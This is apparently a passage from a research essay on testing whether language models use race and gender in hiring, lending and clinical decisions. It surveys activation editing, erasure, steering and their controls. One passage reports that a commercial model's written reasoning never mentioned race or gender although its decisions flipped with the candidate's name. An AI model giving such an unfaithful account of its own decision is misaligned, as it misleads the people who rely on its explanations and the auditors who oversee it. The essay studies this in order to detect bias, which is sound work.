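In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) gives a related reply that does not reduce race to perception. His model has three variables: a category C, a signal S that reliably tracks it, and an outcome Y. The experimenter leaves C alone and changes S to the value it would normally have if C were different. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this when they changed the name on a résumé.

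Weinberger borrows Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society where Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Kohler-Hausmann argues that people make way for Royals, not for capes, so an anthropologist who studied only the effects of capes would misunderstand the society. Weinberger agrees, but notes that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good test of whether people treat Royals differently on pavements. The test works without explaining what royalty is or whether deference is wrong. Similarly, he notes that the value of an authentic painting is a social creation and nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can still change the label and see what buyers offer.

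This seems to answer the claim that social construction makes causal tests impossible, but Weinberger acknowledges two difficulties. First, in some settings it is unclear where the list of signals should end. When actors restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with the candidates' genders swapped, many in the audience disliked the male version of Hillary Clinton and asked why he smiled so much. A fairer test might have changed the smiling too, but then it is hard to say what else should change. Second, his method cannot separate race from class, because any choice of signals already assumes a distinction between the two.

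Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024) that perceiving someone's race changes what other facts about that person mean. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two people, one Black and one White, have no previous arrests. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the clean record is more surprising for the Black defendant, so the prosecutor learns something different from each file. Researchers who make the records identical are therefore deciding which similarities should earn equal treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want them to defend that decision openly.

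### A model only receives signals

The signal reply suits a language model better than a human employer in several ways. The model never meets the candidate, so all its information about them comes from the text. Experimenters can also control both the signal, by changing the name, and the perception it produces, by editing the activations directly. When they study people, they can control only the signal.

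The list of signals is finite but can be long. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* found that race could be predicted fairly well from applications without names, so changing only the name may create a candidate whose name suggests one race and whose career suggests another. Many Black people also don't have distinctively Black names. Gaddis reports that only 19% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers. The effect of such names on a model may therefore be weak evidence of how it treats a Black applicant called Joshua.

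We know that people in the United States treat a name like Lakisha as a sign of a social category, so the question of why the name matters hardly arises with human employers. With a model, we have to establish that the name matters because of what the model has learned about Black people and not because the name is rare. Internal evidence can help. If names, colleges and explicit statements of race all move activations along the same direction, and decisions change with it, the model is probably treating them as signals of one category. An audit of outputs could show that all three change the decision, but not whether they do so in the same way.

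The argument about prosecutors also becomes partly testable. For each credential x, a researcher could compute

Δ(x) = average activation for Black-signalled candidates with x − average activation for White-signalled candidates with x

If the model represented race separately and added it to the rest of the representation, Δ(x) would be the same for every credential x. If Δ(x) changed with x, the model would represent the same credential differently depending on the candidate's race, and no single race direction would capture the whole difference. The small gaps that Karvonen and Marks found after their edit don't show which is the case, because differences that vary by credential can cancel in an average. Even a constant Δ(x) wouldn't refute Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because it wouldn't show which credentials should entitle candidates to equal treatment.

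### Whether class belongs in the direction

Crabtree and colleagues describe two positions on what to do with the class component and endorse neither. On the first, the association between Black names and lower class is part of how racial discrimination works, so removing it would hide some of the discrimination. On the second, the association confounds the signal of race, and researchers should find names that match on class. This second position also has to assume that perceiving race doesn't itself cause people to perceive class.

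Suppose a model rejects Black candidates because it infers that they are poor. An auditor who edits the direction v = r + ½c, which combines race (r) and class (c), will find a large effect, while one who first subtracts the class component will find almost none. Both have measured correctly, and more data won't make their results agree.

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of disagreement from ordinary uncertainty. Better data may reveal an unmeasured cause, but whether education counts as a legitimate qualification or a proxy for accumulated disadvantage is partly a moral question. They propose that auditors record such choices alongside their results. For a race direction, that would mean publishing the names and texts used to derive it and reporting the effect both with and without the class component. The figure with the class component is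 needed to tell whether the model penalises Black applicants for seeming poor, and the figure without it is needed to tell whether the model would treat equally prosperous-seeming applicants alike.

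## Whether the model uses what it encodes

The third premise is that the encoding affects decisions. Here, a model uses an encoded attribute if changing or removing that attribute in its activations, with the input unchanged, changes its output. Mueller and colleagues trace tests of this kind to the philosopher David Lewis. On his account, one event depends causally on another if the first would happen with the second but not without it. A researcher can check this in a network by running it both with and without the encoded attribute.

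### Four edits

Let h be an activation and u a direction of length one, both represented as lists of numbers. The position of h along u, written ⟨h, u⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Most editing experiments change this position and leave the part of h perpendicular to u unchanged.

| Edit | New activation | What happens to the position along u |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αu | moves by α |
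| Erasure by projection | h − ⟨h, u⟩u | becomes 0 |
| Moving to a midpoint | h − (⟨h, u⟩ − b)u | becomes b |
| Patching along a direction | h + (⟨h′, u⟩ − ⟨h, u⟩)u | becomes that of h′, an activation from another input |

Full patching replaces h with h′. If the attribute occupies several directions, the researcher replaces the part of h that lies in the subspace those directions span.

Suppose the activations average 6 along u for résumés with Black-associated names and 4 for those with White-associated names. Projection sets every candidate's value to 0, far from both averages, while moving candidates to the midpoint sets it to 5, one unit from each. Both edits make the two groups identical along u, but projection moves the typical activation five times as far, and later layers may work poorly on values that did not occur in training. This could be why zeroing the race and gender directions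 broke the Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks suspect that the unusually large activations in those models contributed.

### Removing and inserting

Removing the attribute tests whether the information at this place is necessary for the model to produce this output. Inserting it tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the output in a case where the model otherwise would not.

Removing a signal and inserting it can give different results. Suppose a screening model rejects a candidate if either of two components registers a foreign-sounding name. Removing the signal from one component doesn't prevent the rejection, because the other still triggers it, but inserting the signal into one component is enough to cause a rejection. If the model instead rejects only when both components register the name, removing the signal from either one prevents the rejection, and inserting it into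 only one has no effect. A researcher who tries only one kind of edit and finds no effect therefore can't conclude that the model ignores the name.

### Direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought these tests to gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it openings such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the next word being "he" or "she". Their measure is the ratio

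y = probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun ÷ probability of the stereotypical one

For the nurse, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

total effect = y(man) ÷ y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Let z be a part of the network that is a candidate mediator. It has one value when the model processes "nurse" and another when it processes "man", and a researcher can run the model on one word with z set to its value from the other.

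direct effect = y(man, with z as it was for nurse) ÷ y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with z as it was for man) ÷ y(nurse) − 1

The direct effect of changing the word is its effect on y through every route except z, and the indirect effect is its effect through z alone. Activation patching measures the indirect effect. For a screening model, the two words would be two names and y would be the odds of an interview.

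Vig and colleagues measured indirect effects for attention heads, the parts of an attention module that each move information between positions in their own way. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", whose continuation depends on whom the pronoun refers to, and replaced "she" with "he". In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. Most of the other heads contributed little, and many had the opposite effect.

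In the example, the evidence of a stereotype is the starting value of 0.14. The size of a total effect does not measure bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have y(nurse) = 1, but if it responded to "man" as GPT-2 did, its total effect would still be about 12, because "he" is the right pronoun for a man.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, so they can't always be read as shares of it. They do add up in a linear model, and Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that they nearly did for attention heads in GPT-2, which isn't linear. But suppose a model's score is x × z, where x is 1 or 0 depending on the name and z copies x. Changing the name so that x goes from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1. Changing x while z is held at 0 does nothing, and neither does changing z while x is held at 0. The direct and indirect effects are therefore both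 zero, though the total effect is one.

Similarly, patching each neuron in GPT-2 small separately gave indirect effects that summed to 4.0, while patching all of them together gave 112.3. Part of this gap may come from measuring effects as ratios, since ten neurons that each multiplied y by 1.6 would together multiply it by 110. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures. An auditor who added up the effects of individual neurons would have missed almost the whole effect.

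### Two routes that cancel

Heads that push in opposite directions raise a harder problem. Take a toy screening model in which x is 1 for a Black-associated name and 0 for a White-associated one, and q summarises the candidate's qualifications. Race reaches the output by two internal routes:

route A carries +x, route B carries −x

score = q + A + B

The model recommends an interview if the score is above zero. A candidate with q = 0.5 scores 0.5 under either name. The total effect of the name is zero for everyone, so a matched-pair audit of any size would find no discrimination.

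If a researcher sets route A to zero, the candidate with q = 0.5 scores −0.5 under the Black-associated name, and the model rejects an applicant it would have interviewed. If the researcher sets route B to zero instead, a candidate with q = −0.5 rises from −0.5 to 0.5 under the same name, and the model recommends an applicant it would have rejected. In Vig and colleagues' terms, but using plain differences in the score, the indirect effect through A is +1 and the direct effect through every other route is −1, so they sum to zero.

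Whether this model uses race depends on where the researcher intervenes. Removing x before the routes divide changes no decisions, but editing only one route changes many. A claim that the model uses race is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a place in the network and an output.

A partial repair could make a model discriminate. Training a model not to discriminate could plausibly leave an old association in place and add a correction that offsets it. A developer who found the correction, saw that it responded to race and removed it would create the discrimination that an audit had looked for and not found. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model has equal approval rates but unequal internals. It might contain pathways whose effects cancel out, or its internal difference might have no effect on ordinary applications.

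### What erasure guarantees

Before researchers edited large language models by shifting their activations along a direction, they developed ways to delete a property from a model's activations and see what the model could no longer do. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted grammatical properties from BERT, an early Google model that predicts words in a sentence. They repeatedly trained a linear probe to detect a property and projected out the directions it found, until a new probe did not do noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

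Any large edit can damage a model, so two controls tested whether losing the property caused the damage. One removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The other restored the deleted property as an extra input and retrained the final step. If performance recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, unedited | After random removal | After removing the property |
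|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 broad classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe could recover both properties well, but BERT's predictions got worse only when the first was removed. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe recovered a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it. This is the best early evidence that recovering a property with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

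The random control also shows when such a test is not very informative. To delete one detailed grammatical property, the procedure had to remove 738 directions, nearly everything in the activation. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12%. Even restoring the property brought accuracy back only to 74%, so the edit had also removed other information.

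Amnesic probing guarantees only that linear probes cannot recover the removed property at the edited layer. Later layers could sometimes rebuild the property from what was left. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated probing with a single formula and a proof. They showed that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess about a person's group if, and only if, the groups have exactly the same average activation. Many edits achieve this, and theirs is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

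new h = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method reduces to ordinary projection along the difference between two group averages when the activations already have an average of zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations don't meet these conditions. Projection still makes their group averages equal, but it usually changes the activations more than necessary.

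The conclusion can depend on how much an edit disturbs the model's representations. Belrose and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where higher means worse prediction. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the loss was 0.69 with no edit or a random one, 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with an older method. Judged by the increase in loss, the model's dependence on part of speech would look more than twice as large with the older method as with LEACE. In BERT, the layer where the edit had its greatest effect also varied by method, from layer 6 with repeated probing to layer 11 with LEACE.

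Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on fairness, using a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Among people who really belong to a profession, the classifier may recognise one sex more often than the other. Erasing gender from BERT's representation of each biography reduced this gap, averaged over professions, from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the gap rose again to 0.158. The proof covers average scores over all women and all men, but not differences between the women and men within one profession, which a refitted classifier could exploit. It also doesn't cover nonlinear recovery, which Belrose and colleagues suspect nobody can prevent in general without ruining the representation.

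### The résumé experiment

Karvonen and Marks ran the most realistic of these tests. They tested four openly available models and commercial models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which outsiders can audit but not edit. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a one-line legal reminder to three paragraphs on fair hiring, and the main figures are averages over all four.

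As with the open models, gaps appeared only once the prompts included realistic detail. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's description of its own culture, these three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed that gap, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The largest gap in interview rates across these settings was 12 points. Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the talk of diversity on Meta's careers page explained the preference for Black and female candidates. When they deleted it, the gaps stayed about the same size.

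Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped when the candidate's name and pronouns changed. In one pair, the model recommended Tamika Williams on the grounds that skills from a military career would transfer to a technology company. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for having mostly government and military experience.

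The edit that closed the gaps in the four open models has four steps at each layer.

1. Average the activations over all positions in the texts about each group, which gives r₊ and r₋.

2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its usual spread (its standard deviation, σ), and scale the whole list to length one. This is the direction u.

3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩).

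4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation h with h − (⟨h, u⟩ − b)u. Do this for race and gender together, at every position and every layer.

The division in the second step did less harm to the Gemma-3 models, but it means the direction u no longer runs exactly from one group average to the other. The averages can therefore still differ after the edit, and the guarantee that Belrose and colleagues proved doesn't apply. The evidence that the edit worked is that every remaining gap was smaller than 2.5 points.

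Karvonen and Marks measured side effects on scores in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the average interview rate over all candidates. The interview rates below are for the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU, before and after | Interview rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
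| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

They attribute the changes in interview rate mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, but it can't fully account for the increase in Gemma-3 12B. If an edit raised every group to the level of the most favoured one, the average would rise by roughly half the racial gap plus half the gender gap. With both gaps at 12 points, the largest reported, that would be a rise of 12 points, but the rate rose by 13.5. So the edit also raised this model's interview rate for some reason unrelated to closing the gaps. In the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

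Karvonen and Marks also tested a signal that survives anonymisation. They removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities and of broadly similar standing. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit derived from the synthetic texts shrank this gap as well. They regard this as their best evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, though the gap may also have come from what the models associate with race.

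### Race subspaces that did not travel

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got less encouraging results from two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented university and job applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White, and asked the models for a yes or no on each. Gemma admitted 62% of the White applicants and 50% of the Black ones.

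Nguyen and Tan trained a search procedure, instead of subtracting averages, to find a subspace that affects the model's answer as race does. The procedure searches for a part of the activation that, when copied from one applicant to another, has the same effect on the answer as swapping their names. In Gemma, the best subspace for admissions had 500 of 2,048 dimensions, and copying it reproduced the effect of swapping names in 85% of test pairs. In LLaMA, the best result was 72%.

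One way to remove race is to replace each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over many applicants. This cut Gemma's bias score, which measures how much decisions vary with race for the same qualifications, by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Admission rates still weren't exactly equal. White applicants went from the highest rate to the lowest, at 57.5%, while the rate for Black applicants became 62.8%. A second method, projecting the subspace out, worked even better in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everybody.

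Projecting out 500 random dimensions had the same result in both tasks, and a model that rejects everybody has a perfect bias score of zero. An edit that closes a gap is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher also reports how it changed the overall acceptance rate and what a random edit of the same size does.

Next, Nguyen and Tan took the subspace from admissions and applied it to other prompts.

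- In hiring decisions, averaging cut the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7. This was their one success, though projecting out a random subspace also brought the score down to 4.0.

- When the prompt gave the same admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging drove the admission rate from 41% to 4%.

- When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, averaging did cut the bias score, but replacing the entire activation with an average did about as well, so the race subspace added almost nothing.

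In the last case, the pattern of Gemma's admissions by race had also changed. It admitted only 19% of applicants described as White and between 57% and 71% of those in each of the other groups. Gemma therefore handled a stated race differently from a name.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this work and derived their directions from synthetic texts partly to see whether those directions would transfer better, which they did. The two experiments differ in many ways. Karvonen and Marks used models at least four times as large, averaged over many scenarios, and edited one direction per attribute at every layer. Nguyen and Tan fitted hundreds of dimensions to one prompt format and edited one layer at the last position of the prompt. Fitting so many dimensions to one format seems the most likely reason for the difference in transfer, since those dimensions could capture features of the format along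 with race, but neither team varied these choices one at a time.

Nguyen and Tan point out that an edit can close a gap just by disturbing the race information. An edit that changes one applicant's inferred race to another's has to produce an activation that the model could plausibly have computed itself. Insertion therefore requires knowing more precisely where the model encodes race, while a rough idea can be enough for removal.

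### Inserting gender and race into clinical text

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used insertion in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. Women made up 94% of the patients it described with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 76% in US data. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98% and about 64%.

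They then ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male", took an activation at the word "Male", and inserted it at the name of the disease in the original request. To find the best place, they tried each layer and position and computed

rewrite score = (p* − p) ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Male" before the edit and p* the probability after it. A score of 1 means that the edit has made the word certain. The scores peaked at layer 18, on the last fragment of the disease's name.

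At its normal size, the inserted activation did not switch the patients' gender. At double size or more, it made every patient a man, and the text stayed about as fluent as before. An activation taken from the word "prostate" had the same effect, even outside medicine. At five times its normal size, it switched the pronoun in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers whom the model had assumed to be women.

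The result shows that the model can respond to gender at this place, but the activation had to be doubled, to a strength that the sentence about the male patient didn't itself produce. In one clear exception, an activation taken from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without being doubled.

The race the model gave patients was harder to change than their gender. The model described 74% of hepatitis B patients as Asian and 69% of sarcoidosis patients as Black. Edits at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20 shifted these shares, but editing any single layer had much less effect than it had for gender, even when the edit was enlarged. Editing up to eleven neighbouring layers together had more effect. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that the model spreads information about race more widely than information about gender.

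Their last experiments test something closer to a decision. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced every gendered word with a neutral one, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. This time they inserted "Male" or "Female" at the end of the prompt, again at double size. Averaged over four wordings of the question, the model judged patients to be at risk 3.5 percentage points more often with "Female" inserted than with "Male", with a spread of 2.2 points. In a parallel experiment with race, it judged patients to be at risk 8.25 points more often with "Black" inserted than with "White", with a spread of 5.8. When they also asked the model to state the patient's race, it named the inserted race 78% of the time and never named the other.

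For comparison, they also wrote the patient's gender or race into the prompt. The gap was 3.6 points for gender, almost the same as with the edit, and 4.3 points for race, about half as large as with the edit. The difference for race may be noise, given how much the results varied with the wording, or the doubled activation may exaggerate what the model does when it reads that a patient is Black. When an edit and an ordinary change of input have similar effects, that is good evidence that the edit reproduces something the model normally does. Here the evidence is better for gender than for race.

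### The strongest claim

All these results are averages, and each applies only to a particular output. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked open models to set terms for loan applicants who were identical except for a stated race. At low credit scores, one Mistral model proposed higher interest rates for Black applicants but was also more confident about approving them, so it was biased against them in the rates it proposed but not in its approvals. Steering reduced the racial gaps by a third on average and by 70% at best. Cook and Kazinnik say they have no clean way to tell whether the models had absorbed prejudice or had learned to treat race as a sign of risk, and they keep their measure of bias separate from the question of fairness.

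A model with its randomness switched off always gives the same output to the same input, so a researcher can identify exactly which applications an edit changed. These results don't establish what the edit would do with a new prompt, as the bulleted list in Nguyen and Tan's experiment showed.

At most, the experiments support a claim about the average effect of a specific edit on specific prompts in a specific model. For example, Karvonen and Marks tested Mistral Small 24B on 111 information technology résumés, with Meta's description of itself in the prompt. Moving every activation to the midpoint of the race and gender directions reduced the racial gap in interview recommendations from 11 points to less than 2.5. This shows that the gap depended on something the edit changed, but it may not reveal the mechanism that produced the gap.

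## Whether the influence is present in ordinary operation

The fourth premise is about how the model behaves when nobody is editing it. A claim that race influences a model's decisions can mean three different things:

- Actual influence: race changes decisions when the model runs as its operator has set it up, on the applications it really receives.

- Conditional influence: race would change decisions after some realistic alteration, such as a new prompt, further training on a lender's records, or applications that signal race in another way.

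- Artificial influence: decisions change when a researcher pushes the activations a long way along the race direction.

Actual influence affects applicants now, and conditional influence is a risk. Artificial influence matters mainly as evidence of the other two, and it is weak evidence because nearly every model has it. Suppose the later layers turn an activation h into a score ⟨w, h⟩, a weighted sum of its numbers, and the model approves the application if the score is above zero. Adding α times a direction v changes the score by α⟨w, v⟩. Unless ⟨w, v⟩ is exactly zero, a large enough α will flip any decision. Real networks aren't this simple, but the example shows that a flip means little until we know how large α had to be compared with the differences between real applications.

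### Equal approvals, unequal activations

Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment shows how much these kinds of influence can differ. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, each listing a name, a credit score band, an income, a loan amount, the loan's size relative to the property's value, and a county. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, which was typically White in one and typically Black in the other. Gemma-3-12B had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

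The model approved 409 of the applications with White names (27.27%) and 407 of those with Black names (27.13%). The decisions differed in 22 pairs. The model approved only the White-name version in 12 of them and only the Black-name version in the other 10. These counts give a 95% confidence interval for the gap from about half a percentage point in favour of Black names to about three quarters of a point in favour of White names. Tripathy and Buckmann also compared how strongly the model leaned towards approval, which can shift without changing a decision, and found no significant difference by race.

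Changing the name changed the decision in those 22 pairs. But any change of name might change the decision in a few borderline cases, and swapping one White name for another would show how many.

Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the difference in the model's activations, at the last position of the prompt, between the two versions of each application. The length of this average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret the growth as the model amplifying a racial signal and the fall as a final safeguard that suppresses it.

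Some growth in the difference was inevitable. Both versions of the prompt end with the same token, so the difference at that position starts at zero and can appear only as attention brings in information from the name. Activations also grow in general. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that their length often increases by several orders of magnitude between a network's input and its final layers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern from earlier work. A longer difference vector therefore isn't necessarily a stronger signal. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that in networks with the common design, each layer rescales its input before using it, so an activation's direction matters far more than its length.

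The size of the racial difference relative to the activations is more informative. Tripathy and Buckmann report that it was about 1% both at layer 24, where the absolute difference starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. The difference therefore grew about as fast as the activations overall between those layers. The drop at the end is also ambiguous, because models like Gemma rescale their activations once more before converting them into word probabilities. If the last measurement came after that step, the rescaling could account for much of the drop.

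### A push of forty times the natural size

For the steering experiment, Tripathy and Buckmann chose 100 of the pairs at random. The model approved 32 of the White-name versions and 31 of the Black-name versions. For the 32 approved White-name applications, they pushed the activations towards the Black side by adding the average difference, multiplied by a factor between 5 and 40. This had little effect in the early and late layers, but in layers 18 to 24 a factor of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials. They conclude that "fair outputs can mask exploitable internal biases".

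Replacing a White name with a Black one shifts the activations by this difference, on average, at every layer. The audit therefore tested a shift of the size that occurs in ordinary operation, and the net effect was two approvals in 1,500 pairs. The smallest shift in the steering experiment was five times larger, and the largest was about 40% of the activation's own size.

The two results may be consistent without any hidden mechanism. Suppose the approved applicants' scores are spread evenly above the threshold, the score falls in proportion to the push, and a factor of 40 is just enough to flip every approval. A factor of 1 would then flip one approval in forty, or about 10 of the 409. The approval rate would fall by 0.7 points, just inside the audit's margin of error. In that case the name has a very small influence in ordinary operation, and the steering experiment multiplies it by forty.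 If the response isn't proportional, a push of natural size might have no effect.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared natural and enlarged changes to a model's activations. They gave the model ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples, which hid the task. The natural change is the difference between the activations for the two versions. They tried to restore the task in the shuffled version with a steering vector built from the model's activations on correct prompts. They measured success as a share of the gain from copying in the correct activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

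| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the typical natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Effect of the full steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect after shrinking it to natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of copying the correct activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The steering vectors worked at 77 and 26 times the size of the natural change and did almost nothing at natural size. Shih and colleagues conclude that successful steering need not recreate the state the model normally reaches. They tested only one task and one layer in each model, and they chose settings where steering worked well. The information may also have been at other positions or layers, which would explain why copying the correct activation at one layer failed too. The clinical patching experiments needed only a doubling,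 a much smaller increase than these steering vectors required.

When a model does use a value stored in one place, however, a natural-sized edit there can be enough to show it. In the same study, Shih and colleagues trained a model to write down a changing state while it processed a series of moves. They then altered the activation at one written state by the average difference between that state and another. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% when they edited randomly chosen directions.

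### Why large edits can mislead

A large push can create an internal state that no real application would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this divergence harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs never use or causes changes in behaviour that the experiment doesn't detect. They cite experiments that multiply features by up to 15 as a reason for concern.

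Small edits can also produce unnatural states. Grant and colleagues give the example of activations that fill a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations reveals which edits are misleading. They planted extra pathways in four language models, so they knew which edits succeeded only because of a planted pathway. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying the misleading edits, which tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.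 An edit that moves activations unusually far from natural ones therefore calls for more tests, but the distance doesn't prove that the result is false.

It is unclear how often this happens in unaltered models. Liu and Chen found almost no sign of it in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful edits from one deliberately restricted search depended on activity outside the normal range.

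### Controls of equal length

If a push of 40% of the activation's size flips approvals, any push that large might do the same. Tripathy and Buckmann report no test with random vectors to check this. Their placebo, which used differences between names of the same race, flipped far fewer approvals. But the same-race vectors were much shorter than the racial ones, and Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied both by the same factors, so the placebo push was much smaller. The placebo shows that swapping names across races changes the activations more consistently than swapping them within a race, but not that the racial direction has more effect than another direction at equal length.

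Other steering studies include such controls. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) similarly derived directions from average differences, for traits such as flattery and refusal, but used factors no larger than 2. Raj compared each direction with random vectors of equal length, vectors derived from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors that disrupted the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average, while the controls had almost no effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also uses random vectors of the same length as the steering vector.

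Random vectors alone may not be a strict enough control. Shih and colleagues compared their steering vectors with other meaningful directions of the same length, including a vector for a different task. Only the intended vector had much effect in Llama, but three of the others worked slightly better than the intended one in Qwen. A random vector was much weaker in Qwen. For the mortgage model, suitable comparisons would include the average difference between applicants from two counties, or between two groups of White names, scaled to the length of the racial difference.

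Length also complicates another of Tripathy and Buckmann's experiments. Steering in the late layers had little effect, so they tested whether the large difference there was only noise by taking the difference from layers 40 to 46 and adding it at layer 24. The layer 46 difference flipped every approval at a factor of only 10, which they took as evidence that the model amplifies a racial signal that still matters for decisions. But they report no rescaling, and the layer 46 difference is about 1% of activations that are larger than those at layer 24. If the layer 46 activations are four times as large, ten times the layer 46 difference is as long as forty times the layer 24 difference. The late difference would then seem four times as potent only because it is longer.

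Part of the late difference may well be the signal already present at layer 24, since each layer adds to the residual stream. The cosine between the two differences would show how much they overlap, and testing random vectors of the same length would show whether noise that large could also flip approvals.

Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for individual race features with sparse autoencoders at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. They ranked features by how much their activity differed between Black and White names after controlling for the financial details and the county. None of the top-ranked features had a racial meaning. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information is spread over many features or that their dictionaries, with about 16,000 entries each, were too small. Another possibility is that a difference of 1% is smaller than the autoencoder's error in reconstructing an activation.

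### The asymmetry

Tripathy and Buckmann found that pushing approved applications with White names towards the Black side produced denials, but pushing denied applications with Black names towards the White side produced hardly any approvals. They describe this as a one-way bias.

The comparison mixes race with the original decision. Suppose the approved applicants score 1 point above the threshold and the denied applicants 4 points below it. If steering towards the Black side lowers every score by 2 points and steering towards the White side raises every score by 2 points, it would flip all the approvals and none of the denials, even though the effect on the score is the same size in both directions. The model denied nearly three quarters of all applications, so many of the denied applicants may have been far from approval. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report how far the steered cases were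 from the threshold. Comparing changes in the score would avoid the problem, as would matching approvals with denials at the same distance from the threshold.

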